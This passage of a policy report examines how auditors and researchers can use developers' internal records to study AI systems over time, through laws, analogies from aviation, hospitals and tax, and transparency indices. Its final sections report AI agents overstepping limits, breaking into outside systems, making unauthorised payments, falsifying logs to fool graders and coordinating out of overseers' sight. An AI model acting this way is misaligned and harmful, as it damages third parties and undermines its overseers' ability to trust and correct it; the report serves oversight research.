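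A register could help later researchers by showing who was qualified to audit in a given year and who had since been removed. Earlier drafts of the law would also have required the state to keep certain reports for as long as an auditor stayed enrolled and for ten years afterward. This requirement no longer appears in the summary of the final law.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license independent auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

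*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for four layers of control: safety measures during training and use, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

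The accord had no dates until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

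The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the standards they are meant to check are due. That could be useful if they help shape the standards, but doing so would make them less independent when judging whether the company meets those standards. Under the pledge, the auditors' reports also go to the board, so outsiders will see them only if the company publishes them or a law such as SB 315 applies.

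| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year, if they are large frontier developers |
| California, SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; standards still to come | No |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 | No, but auditors must register |
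| Virginia, HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 as a study | No |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December | Promised, but not legally required |

SB 315 lets Illinois designate a federal law or guidance document that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Developers could then comply with the federal requirements instead.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

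None of these measures gives independent researchers access to anything unpublished. The EU's Digital Services Act does so in a neighbouring field, social media and online search. Article 40 lets researchers apply for internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is funding the work, and be able to protect the data. The project must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
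2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether the applicant qualifies. For many large American platforms, that country is Ireland. If the applicant qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
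4. The regulator makes the final decision and can require the researcher to work in a secure environment.

Applications opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. The European Commission's best-known enforcement since then has concerned a simpler right in the same article, access to data that anyone can already see on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Shortly before applications opened, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making access to public data too difficult. Researchers who want internal records can expect slow progress if platforms resist sharing even public posts.

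The procedure would suit AI records because the regulator chooses the researchers, so a developer can't pick friendly ones. Researchers also have to publish, which hired auditors usually don't. A company that objects on grounds of secrecy has to offer an alternative instead of refusing.

The rule would need changes, however. The hiring tool would never have 45 million users, although it could seriously harm the people it scored. An AI version might therefore use the AI Act's list of high-risk uses instead of a number of users. A popular chatbot's search function could pass the existing threshold. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025. But access to data about a search service wouldn't necessarily include the training records or release approvals of the model behind it. Chatbot logs are also more intimate than most social media posts, so regulators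 would have to be stricter about who reads them.

The biggest problem for studies over many years is that a platform can say it doesn't have the data. Article 40 gives access to existing records but doesn't require companies to keep any for future researchers. If the researchers had applied for the hiring tool's logs in 2034 under a similar rule, the company could have truthfully said it had deleted the last of them in September 2030.

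### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to withhold trade secrets and dangerous details, because each extra reader raises the chance of a leak.

Redaction is the easiest option, and it leaves a document that anyone can keep. But the developer decides what to remove, and could remove embarrassing facts along with nearby secrets. Readers can't judge a missing passage from a label such as "trade secret". METR's experience with Anthropic's risk report shows a partial solution, in which an outside reviewer reads the missing passages and tells the public whether they change how the report should be understood. The developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full document, so that anyone later allowed to read it could confirm that nobody had altered the hidden parts.

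On-site review lets the reader see everything but makes the work hard to repeat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a practice in company takeovers, where a small "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in a closed-off "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. A takeover team only has to satisfy one buyer, but an auditor has to convince strangers, some of them years later, which is possible only if a record of the work survives.

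Secure computing rooms can protect both the developer and the auditor. The auditor runs tests on the developer's model without taking a copy, and the developer doesn't see the auditor's questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using chips that keep data sealed off during processing. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

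When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. Financial auditors already qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a client withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with an independent body to settle disputes.

Whether a record stays secret should also depend on its age. The training settings of a model from 2028 would be of little use to a competitor in 2034, while instructions for getting past a biological-weapons filter might still be dangerous. A redaction could therefore carry a date on which the developer must either release the passage or justify hiding it for longer. The laws in California, New York and Illinois instead let the developer destroy the hidden passage after five years without ever publishing it.

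### Who chooses the auditor?

Access to the records is less useful if the auditor wants to please the developer. SB 315 forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

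Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company and that audit firms should avoid depending on a single client. In other industries, a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees raises concern. There are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to keep each client below that share. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors without the money passing through the company they audit, with progress by the end of 2026.

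California's law became weaker on auditor independence as it went through the legislature. Early drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The CalMatters summary now describes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could give a developer a favourable report and take a job there as soon as the audit ends.

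## Should auditors read internal records or a separate set?

Even an auditor with no ties to a developer depends on what there is to read. On 5 March 2028 a manager at the hiring company signed a waiver that let the tool go live without an age test. The auditor could learn of that decision in three ways:

- The company opens its internal records, and the auditor reads what the manager wrote: "No time for the age test before tomorrow's launch. Run it within 90 days."
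- The company supplies an extract: "Launch approved for 6 March 2028, subject to one follow-up test."
- The company writes a separate record for outsiders, such as a yearly report: "We review every release for fairness."

All three statements could be true, but the auditor can learn what the company skipped and why only from the first. It is also the best evidence, because the manager wrote it before anyone knew how the tool would turn out, and colleagues acted on it. However, a manager who expects an auditor to read the waiver might write something vaguer or settle the matter by phone. Opening internal records to auditors could therefore make the records less informative. The evidence on how much this happens comes mostly from outside AI.

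### Accountability capture

Chappidi and colleagues studied how keeping records changes the work that people are recording. They build on the theory of capture, which Philip Agre developed in the 1990s to explain how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. A computer stores only a representation of an activity, made of units that somebody has chosen, and people then adjust their work to fit the units. Agre described five phases. The hiring company might go through them as follows when it starts to record its launches:

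| Phase | What the organisation does | At the hiring company |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Studies an activity and picks out its basic units | Divides a launch into tests, approvals and waivers |
| Articulation | Decides how the units fit together | Rules that a test must come before an approval |
| Imposition | Gets people to work in that way | Tells managers to fill in a form for every launch |
| Instrumentation | Installs the means of recording, and people start to work with it in mind | Blocks a launch until someone ticks "fairness reviewed"; managers learn to tick it |
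| Elaboration | Stores, checks and analyses the records, then revises the system | Finds launches with a tick but no test, and adds a second box |

Accountability capture is this process when it is done to satisfy someone who can demand an account. It resembles Power's point that organisations reshape themselves around audits. The paper gives office attendance as one example. When employers began to track card swipes, some employees swiped in and soon left, which people call "coffee badging". Amazon then redefined a visit as lasting at least two hours. Recorded visits might fall after that change even if people spent just as long in the office as before.

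Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people to see how this works in practice, using Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They started with 400 professionals with software development experience and invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
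| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It keeps them to check that the system works or to find faults | 65% |
| It keeps them to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps them to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% (50 of the 58 respondents called the changes positive) |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
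| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| The organisation must record things it would rather not | 16% |
| Outside organisations had queried or challenged its records | 11% |

Legal duties were a much less common reason for keeping records than performance. Most of these organisations would probably keep records even if no outsider asked for them, which is one reason to use internal records as evidence.

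An auditor would welcome some of the changes in behaviour. One respondent said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Another described people making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements", meaning their performance targets, and changing it back after the audit. An auditor who visited that company on an announced date would have read false information in a real internal database. A log that preserved every edit would have shown both the changes and their reversal.

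The survey can't establish how common evasion is among AI developers. The respondents described their own experience, which nobody checked, and most had worked for five years or less. Their systems had uses ranging from recruitment to logistics. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 23 per cent figure.

It also didn't compare records that outsiders read with purely internal ones. Since 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and only 11 per cent reported a challenge from outside, many of the employees who resisted may have worried about their own managers. A developer could remove that worry without shutting out auditors by keeping these records out of staff appraisals. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies of this kind.

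### Pilots

Aviation has long protected some records for the sake of candour. Congress first legislated on the release of cockpit recordings in 1982 and restated the rule in 1990. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) instead traces the ban on releasing them to the embarrassment that followed the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines flight 1141. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so that the conversation would be on the recorder "in case we crash". The plane crashed moments later because they hadn't set the wing flaps and slats properly.

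Under the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, may not release a cockpit recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. People who sue over a crash can get the recording only if a judge listens to it privately and decides that they can't have a fair trial without it. The court must then limit who hears it and keep it under seal.

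International rules are similar. *Use of Flight Recorders*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, quotes the standard on accident investigations, which lets a country release these records for other purposes only if an authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to present and future investigations. SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety site, explains that people may otherwise stop speaking openly to investigators. Guidance from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adds that crews may see compulsory recording as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face.

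The prediction about candour is plausible, but the Delta case doesn't fit it well, since the crew knew about the recorder and kept joking. A pilot also can't leave something out of an automatic recording, as a manager can with a memo. The privacy argument is stronger for pilots, and it also applies to logs of what engineers type or say at work.

The aviation rule keeps cockpit audio from the public, and usually from the courts, but government investigators hear all of it. A similar rule for AI would let an independent auditor read the internal records in full and publish an extract. This would resemble METR's confidential reviews.

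Extracts from confidential records can reveal more than the publisher intended, as a recent mistake by the NTSB shows. UPS flight 2976 crashed in Louisville in 2025, killing 15 people. Investigators couldn't identify a ringing sound on the flight's audio recording and published spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a sound. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, used AI tools to turn the pictures back into sound in about ten minutes. Other people posted their own versions online. The NTSB took down its public files on every crash while it looked for similar images, and at the end of May 2026 it was still reviewing 41 sets of files. A developer that publishes charts drawn from confidential logs runs the same risk, because it can't know what later software will recover from them.

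An extract can also leave out evidence that helps the people it describes. The published transcript omitted the pilots' tone, and Scott Manley, the engineer who first pointed out the problem, said that they sounded calmer on the audio than they had seemed on paper.

### Hospitals

US hospitals keep separate records for different readers. A 2005 law lets them report errors to patient safety organisations, which analyse the reports and advise hospitals on preventing further harm. These reports have broad legal privilege, so patients who sue generally can't use them. The privilege is meant to encourage hospitals to report, according to government guidance reproduced by Justia (2016). The guidance also says that hospitals must still provide certain other records to outside bodies. Data collected to meet those duties isn't privileged, according to American Data Network's *What Hospitals Might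 Miss About Patient Safety Organization Privilege Protections*.

The results are mixed. The health department's inspector general found that over half of hospitals worked with one of these organisations and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable (HHS OIG, 2019). A later HHS OIG report, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, concluded that the programme had "fallen short" nationally. Hospitals still weren't sure what the law protected, and definitions of harm varied so much that analysts struggled to study national trends.

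The inspector general also checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded known cases of harm to Medicare patients. They had missed half, according to ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. So privilege doesn't guarantee a complete record, but it may still have helped. These figures don't show how many cases hospitals would have recorded without it, and staff can overlook harm for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit.

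### Auditors' tax papers

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court directly rejected the candour argument. Arthur Young audited the accounts of Amerada Hess, an oil company, and as part of the audit wrote papers on whether the company had set aside enough money for taxes it might later have to pay. Such papers identify the "soft spots" in a tax return. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found $7,830 in questionable payments by the company, opened a criminal investigation, and demanded the papers.

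An appeals court had protected them, fearing that companies would otherwise hide things from their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Congress had given the IRS broad powers to demand documents and that only Congress could narrow those powers. The Court also said that an auditor, unlike a lawyer who presents the client's case in the best light, is a "public watchdog" who owes allegiance to investors and creditors.

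The judges expected companies to keep talking to their auditors, because a responsible company wouldn't risk a qualified opinion. This reasoning is weaker for AI. A listed company needs a clean opinion because investors rely on it, but an AI developer may lose very little from a poor safety audit unless customers, insurers or regulators begin to insist on a good one.

In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form on which large companies must list the doubtful tax positions for which they have set aside money in their accounts. The reserves that companies reported to investors now also determined what they had to tell the IRS. Towery, in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, compared confidential tax returns with public accounts from 2007 to 2011. After the change, companies reported smaller reserves but claimed just as many tax benefits. Reserves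 fell more at companies that the IRS audited continually.

Companies had therefore changed the record but not the conduct behind it. Yet Manlove (2025), in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*, finds that the new figures were more accurate. Before the form, companies set aside too much, and only 24 to 48 per cent of the reserves went to settlements with tax authorities. Afterwards that share rose by 21 to 28 per cent relative to the average. Companies may have documented their positions better because they expected the IRS to look at them.

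The two findings are compatible. Having an outside reader can lead people to keep records more carefully, but it can also make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. A researcher who saw reserves fall in 2010 might conclude that companies had become more cautious about tax. Likewise, if developers had to start sending their internal risk ratings to a regulator in 2028, a fall in the ratings that year might mean that models were safer, or that developers were rating them more carefully or more timidly. Rating a few old models again under the new rules would help to separate these explanations.

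### What lawyers advise companies not to write

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Bloomberg Law reported that The New York Times won access even to the diary of OpenAI's president. The two main protections against discovery are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and work-product immunity, which covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit.

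The closest evidence on how these rules affect technical records comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. Companies often have a lawyer hire the technical investigators, hoping that privilege will cover the findings. After courts ordered companies to hand over such reports in two cases, in 2020 and 2021, many lawyers decided it was safer to have no report.

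None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations, because a company that ignored six out of nine could look negligent after the next attack.

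These habits distort the record as well as shrinking it. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good than when it had been poor, so someone who studied the surviving reports ten years later would get too favourable a picture of how companies had behaved. Where a law required documentation, one lawyer would make a separate report for the regulator and keep the privileged one back. This satisfies the law, but the regulator doesn't see the document the company relied on.

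Interviews can reveal such practices but can't measure how common they are, and these interviews were about cyberattacks. AI developers face the same discovery rules, however, so their lawyers have the same reasons to prefer a phone call to a memo about why a model misbehaved. The lawyers in the study often refused to give documents to insurers or regulators, because sharing a privileged document can end the privilege. In a voluntary audit, a developer's lawyers could refuse to share documents for the same reason.

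Privilege has limits that help auditors. It protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts, and it is hard for a company to shield a document it would have written anyway for business reasons. The hiring tool's logs, test results and release approvals would mostly be unprotected. The law is less predictable for investigations with both legal and technical purposes. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reports that some courts remain sceptical of claims that privilege covers data breach reports.

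Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect material produced while responding to an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return require companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule for AI, engineers could argue freely about the cause of an incident, but the developer would have to hand over the logs, the version history and a dated account of what happened. The hospital programme suggests that such protection works poorly if people don't know its limits.

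### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Open internal records | Extract | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | High, if staff wrote them at the time and nobody has edited them | Depends on who made the selection; the auditor needs the original to check it | Low, because the company writes it for the reader, often after the event |
| Candour | At risk if staff fear the reader | Staff may write more freely, but awkward passages can disappear | The internal version may stay frank; the separate one probably won't be |
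| Cost | Little extra to write, but a lot to search, read and secure | Someone has to select and redact each time | Extra writing every year, but quick to read |
| Comparability over years | Poor, because tools, formats and staff change | Poor, unless the rules of selection stay the same | Good, if the questions and definitions stay the same |
| Ease of manipulation | Staff can edit records before a visit or move decisions to phone calls | The company can leave things out | The company can choose flattering words and definitions |

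Separate records are best for comparing one year with the next, while internal records are best for finding out what happened. An auditor can use both by checking a random sample of entries in the separate record against the internal files. Suppose the hiring company lists 400 decisions about its tool, with a one-line summary of each, and 20 of the summaries are misleading. An auditor who picks 60 at random and reads the original documents has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20.

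But if only one summary is misleading, the chance of finding it is 60 in 400, or 15 per cent. The missing age test could easily be that one case. The auditor should therefore read every waiver and release approval in the original, and use random checks for routine decisions. Neither method would catch a decision that the company left off the list.

### Records made at the time

The strongest internal records are those people make when they take a decision. A manager who explained the missing age test in 2034 would know that researchers had found a problem, and might sincerely remember having better reasons than they did. The waiver of 5 March 2028 shows what the manager was willing to sign before the outcome was known. The launch team also relied on it, so a colleague had reason to object if it was wrong. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*,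 an opinion article for accountants, that oversight begins too late without records of this kind and independent checks on them.

Records of launch decisions won't exist if lawyers can advise managers to write nothing. A law could address this by forbidding a launch until someone has completed a short record that answers fixed questions: which required tests the team did not run, who objected and to what, and which version the approval covers.

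Some managers would write defensively, knowing that an auditor might read their answers. But they would find it harder to be vague about whether a test took place than about whether a product is safe, and a false answer is riskier for them than a bland one. If the hiring company had used such a form, the manager would have had to write "age test: not run" before the tool could go live. Engineers could still discuss their doubts in messages that auditors could read only after a serious incident.

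## What have outsiders learned about AI systems from long-run records?

Few outsiders have read the kind of launch record that would have shown the missing age test. Most long-run studies of AI rely on what companies and governments publish, or on tests that outsiders run. In 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, a few researchers also got to read a developer's internal logs.

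### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the size of its training data. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers. The team sent each company its scores, considered any objections, and published the results with reasons.

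| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material that the team collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the Index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the team collected material on the other six | 41 | 95 |

These averages don't form a single series, because the method changed twice. In 2024 the team kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed information in them that they had never published before, partly because they were asked. This new information concerned an average of 16.6 indicators per company, so it could account for most of the 21-point rise.

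The team rewrote the indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They added questions about how companies acquire data and merged several older ones about risks. A company that had earned two points for describing its model's risks might now earn one, for a more specific list, even if it had become no more secretive. Every company failed a new indicator on how far the training data overlaps with the questions used to test the model. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cautions readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the two years.

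The average score also depends on which companies are included. xAI and Midjourney, which were not in the 2024 edition, each scored 14. The other eleven companies averaged about 45.5.

Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, and in 2025 it didn't. The indicators on computing stayed largely the same, so the two years can be compared directly. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to interpret, because the total reflects both lost disclosures and changes to the questions. Rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 criteria could separate the two.

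The Index measures whether a company discloses something, so a false answer could earn the same point as a true one. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team, so a high score partly reflects a company's effort.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to produce a public record of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit and post a summary online every year. They must also tell applicants about the tool.

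The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool picks 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants on behalf of an imaginary job seeker. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

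Those figures don't mean that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. The paper calls this ambiguity "null compliance". It also makes the published reports harder to interpret. Nearly all of them gave impact ratios above 0.8, which could be because most tools treated these groups similarly or because employers with worse results decided they didn't have to publish.

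Officials with better access did find more problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they never learn about.

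Even full compliance would produce a weak record over time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an auditor may leave out particular periods of data if the published results disclose it. Two annual reports on the same tool may therefore cover different periods or use different methods. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the problems they met when reviewing audits under the law. They work for an audit firm and developed software to help employers comply, so they have both experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

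The bias tests the law requires would not have revealed the problem with the hiring tool, because they cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age.

### The UK's register of algorithms

Governments also keep public records of the AI they use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose, and who is responsible for it. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but by January 2025 the public register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. By spring 2026 it held 125, according to the OECD's AI policy site.

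Most of that increase probably reflects departments catching up with their paperwork. The government had promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. It did so, but the promise didn't cover the public bodies attached to departments or tools that departments adopted after March. The number of records therefore doesn't show how many tools the government uses or how quickly that number is growing.

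Each record lists its publication date and template version, so a reader can tell how old the description is but not whether it is still accurate. A record from 2024 might describe a tool that a department has since left unchanged, rebuilt, or stopped using.

The clearest use of the register so far has been to check the government's progress in filling it. The Public Accounts Committee cited the low number of records when it criticised departments for being slow. Estonia translated the standard and tried it out, but this tested the template rather than the contents of the records. There is little public evidence that anyone has used the records to follow one tool over several years.

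Since February 2025, Australia has required each federal agency to publish a statement about how it uses AI. A year later, ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these statements were hard to find or gave little information.

### Reconstructing the incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 gave outsiders their first detailed view of a developer's logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during security tests. The company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are complete records of what a model wrote and did during a test.

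That search missed another batch of transcripts in which the models had had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could look into the January incident only because it had kept the transcripts for seven months.

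#### What the logs established

Logs are good evidence of what the models did. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

The logs were less useful for explaining why it happened. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In July Anthropic took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

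The new evidence came from experiments on the saved transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received from other software, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model partway through the transcript and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to say so, but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

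These experiments required the old model as well as the transcripts. If the company had kept only the transcripts, it would have had only its July explanation.

Logs of models' written reasoning may become less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its new model, Astra, reveals about possible misbehaviour. A researcher who counted worrying passages in the logs of successive models might then find fewer because the logs revealed less, and mistake this for better behaviour.

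#### Who chose the evidence

For its assessment, Anthropic chose which transcripts to search, designed the experiments, and used AI models to classify most of the results. It acknowledges that its staff couldn't check every classification by hand. The four incidents spanned seven test runs, and Anthropic published the transcript of one, from Mythos 5. Outsiders can read that transcript and dispute the company's interpretation, but they can't check whether the other six support it.

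METR is in a better position to check because its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and OpenAI let in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still going on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

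At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later gave them a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. It selected these with a simple search for any agent that used the main message board. The second set was easier to trust because the selection rule was explicit and included agents that had done nothing dramatic.

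The investigators also tested whether their collection of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't prove that the collection was complete, since even if every sampled message had a matching transcript, about 3 per cent of all the messages could still lack one. Any auditor could copy this check, which works because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

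The records still had serious gaps:

- Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to work these out.
- Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The examples that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out that some agents had deleted evidence.
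- Agents had used an earlier message board in June. According to OpenAI, its messages disappeared on 6 July, when the company replaced the system that held them.

The falsified entries show that agents, as well as developers, can have a reason to alter a log. These agents were trying to fool the software that they thought would grade them.

The amount of material was another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its work and suspect that it described the agents in the transcripts too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

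OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators kept the right to say whether anything important was missing, and wrote that nothing was, except where they had noted it. Their inquiry didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the models or handled its own investigation. With transcripts and six days, they could establish much of what the agents did, but not what in their training had caused it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full outside inquiry requires, among other things, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and a way to search the training data.

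#### OpenAI's published cases

In September OpenAI began publishing shorter reports on other incidents. The scheme covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

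Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them months later. In one, a model being tested made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

In another June case, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had tried to block it. Doubts about whether this was ethical appear several times in the model's written reasoning. The automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them.

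OpenAI described the website but didn't name it, which makes the report hard to check. If readers knew which agency ran the site, they could ask it whether its logs matched the reported dates and amount of data. OpenAI also writes the accounts itself and chooses which cases to publish, so the 19 cases show that certain things happened but not how often.

An affected organisation can also lose its own evidence when an incident is discovered late. Forlini reports that OpenAI added four cases in October, all from June, and hadn't known about three of them until August or September. An organisation that deletes its server logs after 60 or 90 days could lose its record of such an incident before learning that it had happened, and would then have to rely on the developer's account.

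### Logs that belong to someone else

Outsiders discovered some incidents without the developer's help because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits, dating back to mid-May, by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI already knew about the edits but hadn't told the public. It explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

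Fortune (2026) reported another such trace on Vanderbilt University's public statistics page, which showed that agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. Anyone could read the requests, which contained one user's access key and the agents' searches for FBI crime data.

These records are strong evidence because the developer didn't write them and couldn't edit them. Outsiders can also use them to find what a company has left out of its own account. But a wiki's edit history doesn't show what task an agent had been given, which version of the model it ran on, or whether anyone at the company was watching, so the researchers needed OpenAI for that information.

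### Repeating the same test

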